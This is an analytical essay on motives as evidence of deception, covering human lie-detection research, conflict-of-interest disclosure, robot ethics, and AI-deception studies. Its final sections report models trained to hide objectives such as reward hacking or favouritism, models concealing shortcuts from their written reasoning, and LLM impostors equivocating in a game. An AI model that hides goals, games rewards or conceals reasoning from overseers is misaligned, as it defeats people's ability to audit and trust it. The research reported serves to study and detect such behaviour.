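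These figures are remarkable, given that the best of 292 earlier groups of judges had scored 73%. But they depend on every speaker having followed the incentive, which Bond and colleagues accept is uncommon outside the laboratory. If only 60% of the speakers with a reason to lie had lied, as in Levine's experiments, a judge who judged by the incentives would have been right about 80% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time about speakers with a reason to lie. The lies in this experiment also hurt nobody, and the experimenter had more or less requested them.

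A more basic problem is that the instructions contained more than a motive. The judges learned from them whether the speaker was describing a favourite or a least favourite course, and which answer would let the speaker go home. They therefore knew the truth and had only to guess that a student would rather leave than stare at a clock. They were like a car buyer who has already heard from a mechanic that the wheels are bad and wonders whether the seller will praise them.

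Bond and colleagues give a contrasting example in which the listener doesn't know the truth. A man on trial for murder denies that he did it. He has an equally strong motive to deny it whether he is guilty or innocent, so his wish to avoid prison can't help the jury decide which he is. In the experiment, incentives separated the liars from the honest speakers because the two groups had different incentives.

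### What suspicion does to a listener

A motive may change how carefully people listen to someone, even when it doesn't show whether he is lying. In 1990, Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller had people read a student's essay on a controversial subject. Some readers learned that the student had been given no choice about which side to argue. They still tended to think he believed what he wrote, a common mistake. Other readers learned that he had chosen his side but knew which one his professor favoured. They were much more reluctant to draw any conclusion about his real opinion.

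A possible ulterior motive made readers more cautious than an outright order did. Fein and his colleagues argue that this is because suspicion makes people consider several reasons for an action at once, when they would normally settle for the most obvious. The suspicious readers didn't decide that the student was insincere, and they had no good reason to, since he might have agreed with his professor.

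Children take some time to learn this kind of caution. Candice Mills and Frank Keil, in *The Development of Cynicism* (2005), told children stories in which a character made a claim that either served or went against his own interests, for example about who had won a close contest. Children gave less weight to the self-serving claims by second grade, at about seven or eight, but not in kindergarten. Even the children who had learned to discount such claims mostly explained a false one as a lie. Only the older children, at about sixth grade, readily accepted, as adults do, that the character's interests might have biased him without his realising it.

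*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (Schemmel, Steinhagen et al., 2020) examined a much more serious accusation. The 300 participants, nearly all students, read a statement by a Ms K., who said that a coworker had tried to sexually assault her in her office. One group first read that the coworker suspected her of wanting revenge because he had won a promotion over her, and that a colleague had heard her shouting at him two days earlier. A second group first read that the two had always worked together without trouble and that she had recently won a promotion. A third group read no background on either of them.

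The researchers also wrote three versions of her statement. The richest was nearly 1,000 words long and had many features that are more common in true accounts than in invented ones, such as unusual details, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. The other versions had fewer of these features, and the sparsest was about 300 words long. The table shows how many participants thought she was telling the truth.

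| Version of the statement | No background | No apparent motive to lie | Possible motive to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 82% | 94% | 88% |
| Medium | 88% | 91% | 59% |
| Sparse | 84% | 74% | 52% |

Participants in all three groups could tell that the statements differed in quality. Those with no background information believed Ms K. whichever version they read. Those who had heard of a possible motive believed the rich statement and were far more doubtful about the others. Hearing of the motive seems to have made them take into account the statement's quality, which they would otherwise have noticed but ignored.

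Schemmel and colleagues suggest that this might improve people's judgments. Their experiment can't show whether it does, because they invented all the statements, so none was really true or false. It does show that the extra caution would harm some women who tell the truth. If a woman really had been assaulted, but gave a short account and had once quarrelled with the man, about half of readers would think she was lying. A motive for revenge is also poor evidence of lying in a case like this, because being assaulted would itself give someone that motive.

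In an experiment Levine ran as a graduate student, even the participants he had made most suspicious believed more statements than they rejected. Stel and colleagues argued in 2020 that distrust makes people worse at recognising the truth, because they start to rely consciously on false ideas about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds this implausible. He thinks most supposed signs of lying are useless rather than misleading, so relying on them shouldn't make people less accurate than chance. He expects careful thought to help when the content of a statement offers useful clues, as it may have done for Ms K.'s readers.

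People can expect lies and still fail to spot them. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schul and others correctly told judges that at most a third of the events they were about to see would be deceptive. The judges could have scored at least 67% by believing everything, but they tried to pick out the deceptive events and scored less than 60%.

A generally distrustful character doesn't seem to help either. A large replication found that trusting people were more inclined to believe what they heard but were no better or worse at distinguishing lies from truths. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) looked for a more general link between how much people trust others and how readily they judge statements to be true, and found no evidence of one. The readers of Ms K.'s statement could see why she in particular might be dishonest about that subject, which is different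 from thinking that people are often dishonest.

### When the adviser admits his interest

Listeners sometimes learn of a motive because the speaker has to reveal it. Cain notes in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron rated its stock "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in fees over fifteen years, and many analysts worked for banks that wanted such business. The United States responded mainly by requiring analysts to disclose these conflicts of interest, so that investors could treat their advice with skepticism.

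Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects people who receive advice. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they divided 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators, and had the estimators guess the value of the coins in six jars. The estimators saw the coins only briefly and from a distance, and earned more the closer their guesses were. The advisers could study the jars properly before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators advised by the second group knew how their adviser was paid.

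Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but not sceptical enough. It also made the advice worse, because advisers exaggerated more when their interest was disclosed than when it was secret. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jar holds $15. An adviser with a secret interest suggests $18, and the estimator subtracts $1 and guesses $17. If she knows about his interest, he suggests $23, and she subtracts $4 and guesses $19. She discounts his advice by four times as much, but her guess is off by $4 instead of $2.

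Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, investigated two reasons why advisers do this. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount his figure can raise it in advance. The other is that disclosure relieves his conscience, so he feels less obliged to be careful once he has warned her. Don Moore told Relias Media that participants in the earlier experiment "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more."

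Estimators also have a harder problem than the official in the model of public spending, who knew exactly how much more the engineer wanted her to spend. A patient who learns that a drug company pays her doctor doesn't know how much, if at all, the money has changed his advice. Research that Cain reviews suggests that patients accept that such payments influence doctors in general but can rarely imagine them influencing their own. Some people may even trust a doctor more for disclosing the payments.

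People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In an experiment by Russo and Shoemaker that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a date. They then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses followed the dates they had calculated, although a phone number obviously has nothing to do with Attila. An adviser's estimate should be even harder to ignore, because it is at least about the jar in question.

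Cain adds that disclosure can put pressure on the listener. A client who knows her adviser earns a commission may feel that refusing his recommendation would be unkind or look like an accusation. She may then follow his advice even though the disclosure made her trust it less.

Another difficulty is that advisers with a conflict of interest often believe what they say. In the first experiment of *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?*, advisers with a personal stake recommended the product that benefited them more often than other advisers did, and they passed on less of the information that counted against it. Advisers without a stake rated the information that mattered to the client as more important than the rest, while those with a stake rated both about equally. Their interest had apparently affected what they thought as well as what they said, so their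 selective disclosure may not have been simply deliberate paltering. A client who asks only whether such an adviser is lying may decide, correctly, that he isn't, and then trust him too much.

Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Bias in medicine is seldom so obvious. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) makes a similar point about talks and journal articles, where disclosure is now standard. It quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who objects that disclosure leaves the audience to guess whether a conflict has affected what a doctor says, which usually only a specialist could tell.

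The remedies that seem to work give listeners something besides knowledge of the speaker's motive. In the last of their 2011 studies, Cain and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Robertson, a law professor, found that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when they could also turn to an unbiased adviser. Competition may also help. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with jars of coins, using advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

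### Offers that seem too good

People who know about a conflict of interest often discount too little, but they can easily discount too much when they have to imagine the motive themselves. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, ran ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. Their term "phantom costs" refers to the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer is too generous for no obvious reason.

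In the first experiment, a student with a box of chocolate-chip cookies approached people who were sitting alone on a university campus. He said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. He offered some people a free cookie and others $2 to eat one. Among the 182 people whose responses counted, 39.4% of those offered a free cookie ate it, compared with 20.5% of those offered $2. Many people explained that they had thought something was wrong with the cookies.

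Most of the other experiments asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. In one, people were less willing to open a lobby door for a stranger if he offered them $100 than if he offered nothing, and some suspected that the stranger offering money was planning a robbery. In another, people imagined being construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour. They became more willing to take a job as the pay rose to $35, then less willing as it rose further. On a scale from −10 to 10, their willingness averaged 4.09 at $15 an hour and 0.58 at $960.

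These people suspected a catch without knowing what it was, like the doctor asked for Vicodin. Their guesses about the construction job included a scam, illegal work, a location in a war zone and a misprint in the advertisement.

Vonasch and colleagues don't think that refusing such offers is irrational, and that seems right for a building job at $960 an hour. The cookie offer is a better example of the harm suspicion can do. People who refused it lost a snack and $2 because they couldn't think of an innocent reason for the offer. An honest person who wants to be generous to strangers has to overcome the same suspicion, and offering more will increase it.

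People are more willing to accept a suspiciously low price when they are given a reason for it. In an experiment about flights in Indonesia, people were less willing to take a flight that cost $15 than one that cost $205, when the alternatives cost $235 and $275. They became more willing to take the $15 flight after reading that its seats were small and uncomfortable. The seats gave them a less worrying explanation for the price than the crashes they had been imagining.

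This is useful advice for honest sellers, but dishonest ones can follow it too. In another experiment, a woman in a park offered people $20 to walk down a particular path. They were more willing to do it if she said she was on a game show and would win if they went. They had only her word for this, and someone luring people into a trap could have said the same.

### How far a motive goes as evidence

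In these experiments, a motive comes close to proving deception only when the listener already knows a lot more. Bond's judges knew which answer was true and which one the speaker would prefer to give. They could also be sure that the speakers weren't mistaken, because people know which courses they liked. A car buyer who has seen the worn wheels and knows about the seller's commission still can't be sure the seller isn't mistaken. He may have persuaded himself that the wheels are fine, as advisers with a stake in their advice often seem to do.

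Without such knowledge, a motive can only make deception more likely, and how much more depends on whether honest speakers would have the same motive. Nearly all car sellers want to sell, so that motive reveals little about any one of them. A bonus for selling this particular car by Friday is more informative, because most sellers don't have one. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with the view that people combine such clues by Bayesian reasoning, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 cars. They find that the two often predict the same behaviour.

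Knowing a speaker's motive can also help a listener choose what to ask. Levine has found that questioning alone makes people more inclined to believe a speaker but no better at judging whether he is lying, while well-chosen questions can improve their accuracy. If the buyer knows about the Friday bonus, he can ask whether the price will be the same on Monday.

The strongest result is that people with no reason to lie almost never do. It is also the hardest to use, because speakers often hide their reasons for lying, so a listener can rarely be sure that a speaker has none.

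## Studies of deceptive robots and AI systems

The goal behind a robot's words may belong to the company that built it or the person who switched it on. Someone talking to a robot therefore can't be sure that the robot itself wants anything, whereas a buyer who distrusts a car seller can at least assume that the seller does. Robots can also be the targets of deception, because they have to listen to people, and some of the people that a public service robot meets will want to trick it.

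### The case for robots that lie

Bridewell and Isaac argue in their 2017 book chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues* that robots working with people must be able to recognise deception and sometimes to deceive.

A robot should be able to recognise deception because, if it checked only whether statements were true, someone could manipulate it with well-chosen facts. A robot in charge of a hospital's painkillers, for example, would need to be able to represent any ulterior motive a patient had for requesting Vicodin.

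The claim that robots should deceive needs more defence. Isaac defended it in his interview with Gizmodo with an example from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL, the spaceship's computer, is the only one on board who knows the mission's secret purpose, and it ends up killing members of the crew. Isaac blames this on HAL's inability to deceive. He argues that if HAL had known how to lie, it could have hidden the purpose from the crew until they reached Jupiter. This example is less reassuring than he seems to intend, because the surviving crew would have gone on risking their lives for a purpose that their employers hid from them, which is what Korsgaard objects to. The employers could have avoided the problem by telling the crew the purpose of the mission.

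Isaac also puts a robot in the place of Kant's householder. Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. When a murderer asks where his victim is, a robot can only keep quiet unless it is able to lie and send him the wrong way. But the robot first has to work out that he is a murderer, which he will presumably try to hide. If it mistook an anxious relative for a murderer, it would mislead someone entitled to an answer.

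Most of the lies Bridewell and Isaac have in mind are more ordinary. Bridewell mentions the "Scotty Principle", named after the engineer in *Star Trek*, which is to triple one's estimate of how long a complex task will take. This makes the worker look efficient and protects the supervisor from making plans that a small delay would ruin. But a supervisor who noticed the habit would start dividing the estimates by three, much as buyers learn to discount a seller's exaggerated praise.

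Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, thinks that even kind lies can do harm. If a man always tells his partner that her clothes look good, she can't rely on his opinion of them when she needs it, even if she still trusts him about everything else. Sætra worries more that, because people respond socially to robots as they do to other people, those who learn to distrust robots may become less cooperative in general. He doesn't measure this effect. He also cites an experiment in which machines got more cooperation from human players when they didn't disclose that they were machines, which gives designers a reason to run the risk.

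Bridewell told Gizmodo that a robot can't simply put false beliefs into people's heads, because listeners can always weigh what they hear against its source and context. But in lie detection experiments, people judging strangers did little better than chance. *Deception detection in educational AI*, a study of Japanese middle school students that uses four kinds of deception from Isaac and Bridewell, adds that robots lack the biometric cues people look for in each other. Those cues are of little use with people either, so their absence may not matter much.

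Isaac doesn't see why a lying robot should be more frightening than a lying person, as long as the robot has something that functions as a conscience. One difference is that a manufacturer can install the same lie in every robot it sells, so the lie can reach more people than a human liar would meet.

### Appearances and hidden abilities

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher finds Bridewell and Isaac's account useful but incomplete, because it covers only speech. Robots can also mislead people by how they look and move, without saying anything false. In one of his examples, a robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a polite person might, while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

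For Danaher, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal and serves an ulterior end, whether the robot's own or someone else's. He then sorts robot deceptions by what they are about:

- *External state deception* is about the world, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell her treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability that it lacks.
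- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or internal state that the robot has, such as a camera that is still running.

Danaher thinks that the same moral rules should apply to a robot that misleads people about the world as to a person who does so. The harder question is whether a robot deceives its owner by acting as if it were fond of her. Sherry Turkle, a prominent critic of such robots, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Danaher disagrees, citing a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people rely on behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves affectionately, and in enough different ways, he thinks its owner is justified in treating the affection as genuine.

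Danaher doesn't think a robot's lack of a brain is enough reason to dismiss its feelings. He imagines discovering that a person who had always acted normally had no brain tissue. Such a person may be impossible, but he thinks we wouldn't dismiss her feelings. He accepts, however, that a robot can give a false impression. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that is affectionate one day and works against its owner the next may be a false friend.

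His argument overlooks that people's behaviour is such good evidence of their feelings partly because nobody designed their expressions to please us. If a company programs a robot to seem affectionate because affectionate robots sell, that explains the behaviour whether or not the robot feels anything. The company's motive makes the behaviour weaker evidence of affection, just as a commission makes a seller's praise weaker evidence of quality. This doesn't prove that the robot feels nothing, but it gives the owner a reason for doubt that she doesn't have about her friends.

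*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still hesitate to hurt it or start to care about it. If deception requires a false belief, these cases aren't deception, though they could still involve manipulation.

Danaher is most critical of robots that conceal what they can do. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which rest on shared history and a sense of belonging. On Margalit's view, you betray someone when you give her good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant. Danaher notes that companies market some robots as companions and carers, and that people who live with these robots share experiences with them and may come to feel at home with them. He concludes that such a relation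 can be thick enough to carry duties of loyalty. On his account, a companion robot that secretly records its owner for a company betrays her, which makes the recording worse than ordinary digital spying.

Danaher admits the irony that his argument works only if a robot's friendly behaviour can create a real relation, so someone who thinks that robot affection is always fake can't use it. Such a person could instead say that the company betrayed the owner, because it invited her trust when it sold her a companion. Danaher mentions the related option of holding robots or their makers to the duties of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients, but notes that these duties currently cover only a narrow range of professional relationships.

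### Whose motive is it?

In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes love letters for a handsomer man, Christian, and Roxane falls in love with Christian, believing he wrote them. Danaher thinks Roxane should have asked whose motives Christian's signals served, and that people should ask the same about any deceptive robot. He is comfortable saying that a robot has goals, since even a simple algorithm works towards some output. But the goal that explains a deception may well belong to the designer or manufacturer.

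Sætra argues that some human is always responsible for what a robot does. He compares robots to elaborate costumes that their designers wear to a masquerade. Even when a robot's behaviour is unpredictable, he holds the people who made it that way responsible.

Sætra's account seems right about a robot that films its owner because a company wants the footage. It is less helpful when a robot learns to deceive as a means to some other goal, which Danaher thinks a sophisticated robot might do. Sætra tells us whom to hold responsible, but not whose motive explains the deception. If a man lets a dangerous dog loose in a park and it bites someone, he is responsible, but his wishes don't explain why the dog bit that person and not another.

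A robot may mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Paro is a furry robot seal that care workers use to comfort older people. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet, but a person with dementia may come to believe that it is fond of her. Some robot ethicists argue that the robot still deceives her. They point out that some people with dementia take baby dolls for real babies and try to feed them, although the manufacturers designed the dolls as toys. Sætra also defines deception by its effect on the person misled and doesn't require an intention.

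An advantage of this approach is that a company can't excuse itself by saying it only meant to entertain people. But if a doll deceives whoever mistakes it for a baby, then a straight stick that looks bent in water is deceptive too. Even without this approach, a company can be responsible for negligence if it should have foreseen the mistake, as Shiffrin thought the advertiser of Anacin-3 was.

The ulterior-motive view has a different advantage here because it distinguishes between manufacturers. A manufacturer that noticed a patient's mistake and kept quiet to protect its sales has put something above truthfulness, while one that would gladly correct the mistake, even if it sold fewer seals, has not. The patient's false belief and any harm it does her are the same in both cases.

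### Signals that benefit the sender

Researchers who study AI systems often want a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions but still excludes dolls and bent sticks. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, take one from biologists' work on animal signals. On their definition, an AI system deceives if the following things happen:

1. The system sends a signal, which can be a sentence, an action or a strategic silence.
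2. The receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the system's own.
3. The receiver acts in a way that is reasonable given that belief.
4. The action benefits the system, or could benefit it.

Chen and colleagues use invented references to show how deception differs from error. A chatbot without access to the literature may produce a reference that doesn't exist, which is a mistake even if the reference impresses the user. They call it deception only if the system is more likely to produce such references when they bring a benefit, keeps doing so in similar situations, and changes what users believe and do as a result. Researchers can check these conditions without deciding whether the chatbot intends anything.

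Chen and colleagues keep Bridewell and Isaac's idea that deception serves some purpose other than informing the listener. They drop the ranking of goals, so nobody has to decide which norms apply to a chatbot or whether it has ranked another goal above them. They therefore don't count bullshit as deceptive if the speaker benefits only by coincidence, whereas Bridewell and Isaac do.

Their definition still requires researchers to compare the receiver's belief with the system's own. To do that, they must find out what the system takes to be true, whether or not it has a mind.

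Requiring that the deceiver benefit also excludes some lies that most people would call deception. In Levine and Schweitzer's game, some senders lied to the receiver to win her a dollar, at a cost of 25 cents to themselves. If they benefited simply by getting what they wanted, then nearly any deliberate signal benefits its sender, and requiring a benefit excludes as little as requiring an ulterior motive did when the pleasure of lying counted as one.

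With AI systems, it is often unclear who the sender is. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's bad business plan and she renews her subscription. The company gains $20, but the chatbot gains nothing in any ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues could say that the praise serves the chatbot's objectives if its training rewarded pleasing users. That is reasonable, but then we can't say whether the praise was deceptive without knowing what the training rewarded.

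### How people judge deceptive robots

Most people aren't troubled by these difficulties when they hear about a particular robot. In *Can a robot lie?*, Kneer (2020) recruited 399 people online and analysed the answers of the 333 who met his criteria. They read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions the manager had left the hotel without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true.

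When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had. In every version, roughly 80% or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

Kneer concludes that people apply the ordinary concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. But his story states that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, even when Ken is a robot. Participants who accepted this only had to notice that Ken said the opposite of what he thought. The experiment doesn't show whether they would attribute thoughts to a real robot at a reception desk.

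It also didn't ask participants about the manager, who benefits from the lie. Kneer worries that if people blame robots for lying, they may put too little blame on the humans who use them, for example in deceptive marketing and political smear campaigns.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 500 people about Danaher's kinds of deception. Each participant read one of three stories. In one, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot carer when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In another, Alex rents a holiday house where the cleaning robot records video without Alex's knowledge. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker, Anita, carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. Anita tells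 the robot to stop and asks another worker to take over.

| Story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Participants who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carer's answer about Maria's husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
| The cleaning robot's secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| The shop robot's remark about being sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |

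Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the shop robot's complaint, but their average approval of the two differed by 62 points. This suggests that people can call something deceptive without condemning it, as Isaac hoped they would. However, the ratings in Maria's story varied widely.

Rosero and colleagues also asked participants how they would justify what the robot did. For the lie to Maria, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, while only 10 said nothing could justify it. For the shop robot, 44 people suggested it was trying to bond with its coworkers, and 38 thought it had no justification. For the filming, 23 people suggested security (the story mentions recent robberies in the area), 15 suggested somebody wanted to check the cleaning, and 58 said it couldn't be justified.

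Rosero and colleagues think these answers support Isaac and Bridewell's account of deception, in which another goal overrides truthfulness. But they had asked participants for a justification, and almost any justification will name a goal. Maria's story also explains at length why the truth would hurt her, while Alex's gives no reason for the filming. People may have disapproved of the filming partly because they had to imagine the motive, but being filmed in a holiday home is also alarming whatever the motive. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the owner kept the recordings only in case of a burglary and others that he sold them.

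Rosero and colleagues suggest participants may have experienced the filming as a betrayal. It would hardly be a betrayal on Danaher's account, because Alex has no thick relation with a cleaning robot in a rented house. A hidden camera on a bookshelf might have horrified participants just as much.

When Rosero and colleagues asked participants whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read about the filming named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. Only 32 said that nobody else had deceived Alex. In the other two stories, about three-quarters of participants named only the robot, although some of them said it was just doing what someone had programmed it to do. People seem to ask Danaher's question about Cyrano when a robot's behaviour obviously serves somebody else, but they often seem to forget it when the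 robot appears to be acting for itself.

Filming of this kind has already happened. Rosero and colleagues describe an *MIT Technology Review* report that test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had captured images of children and of people on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, had contractors label such images to improve its software, and some of the images ended up on social media. The company said the people in the pictures had agreed to the image collection. But they may have signed the agreement without imagining what it would mean, and in that case their consent would be a poor answer to the Kantian complaint.

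### Searching AI models for hidden objectives

Developers can investigate a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, far more thoroughly than a buyer can investigate a seller. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, erase the conversation and start again, or examine the calculations inside it. To find out how much these methods help, researchers train a model to pursue an objective and see whether an investigator can discover it.

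Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by methods its designers didn't want, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The model's "goal" here is whatever the researchers trained it to pursue, so they know the right answer, unlike doctors trying to understand why a carer invented a child's illness.

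A human team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test for AI investigators. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it wouldn't admit to when asked. One model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another withheld information from users who might harm animals. The investigator was a program running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since surpassed. It questioned each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

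The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

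The investigator's successes and failures resemble those of human listeners. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another. The hint about the motive helped the investigator decide what to ask next, as learning about a seller's bonus helps a buyer.

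In other cases the investigator had good evidence but misread it. One model became more cheerful as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for an attempt to please the user. Another tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but often led them to confess to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

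Sheshadri and colleagues use the term hidden "behaviors", which suits many of their models better than "goals". For example, a model that grows more cheerful needn't be aiming at anything. They say another model "secretly wants" its users to become attached to it, but an investigator can discover that it steers conversations towards emotional bonds without knowing whether it wants anything.

The investigator also knew from the start that each model was hiding something. This made its task easier than the one most deceived people face. Kagan's businessman, for example, never suspected that there was anything to find. The results measure how often an investigator can identify a hidden tendency when it is looking for one, but not how often it would notice one unprompted or wrongly accuse a model with nothing to hide.

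*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models (2026)* describes a method that compares a model's internal activity with that of a panel of reference models and analyses whatever the comparison leaves unexplained. The researchers planted three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and slipping in praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked pattern corresponded to the planted objective. This is impressive, but the researchers ranked the patterns by comparing text in which the model displayed the objective with text in which it didn't. An auditor who didn't know the objective wouldn't know which texts to compare.

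The reasoning that a model often writes out before it answers may make its motives easier to learn, but it isn't always complete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that penalising a model for shortcuts it discussed in its written reasoning made unmentioned shortcuts more common.

### When the game supplies the motive

Researchers can also study a model's deception by giving it an explicit reason to deceive. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of a language model play 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who try to finish their tasks. The rest are impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without getting caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject.

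Each copy of the model got its role and objectives from its instructions, so it is clear what counts as its goal. The other players know that impostors exist and what their goal is, but have to work out who the impostors are.

Milkowski and Weninger used another AI model, Gemini, to label the players' remarks. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being strictly false. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed something. The rest were missing or too garbled to classify. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but none of these kinds of deception reliably predicted who would win.

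The figure for equivocation may be too high. About 98% of what the players said was a proposal or request, such as suggesting that everyone check a particular room next, and an innocent crewmate could make that suggestion in the same words as an impostor. Gemini agreed with human judges on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks, but two humans agreed with each other on only 73%, so it may often be unclear whether a remark is evasive. The players were all copies of Llama 3.2, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might lie more often or more effectively.

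Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the models told few outright lies because their training discouraged false statements while the game rewarded misleading ones. If so, an impostor is more like Mary, who hid her date with Valentino by saying only true things, than like a speaker who simply puts winning above truthfulness. Isaac and Bridewell's 2014 definition would then fail to cover the impostor, as it failed to cover Mary.

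Chen and colleagues' definition also has trouble with these remarks, but for a different reason. It counts a signal as deceptive only if it changes what the receiver believes and does, and an evasive answer may not change any votes. A crewmate reading the transcript afterwards would probably still say the impostor had been trying to deceive her, because she would now know which side it was on.
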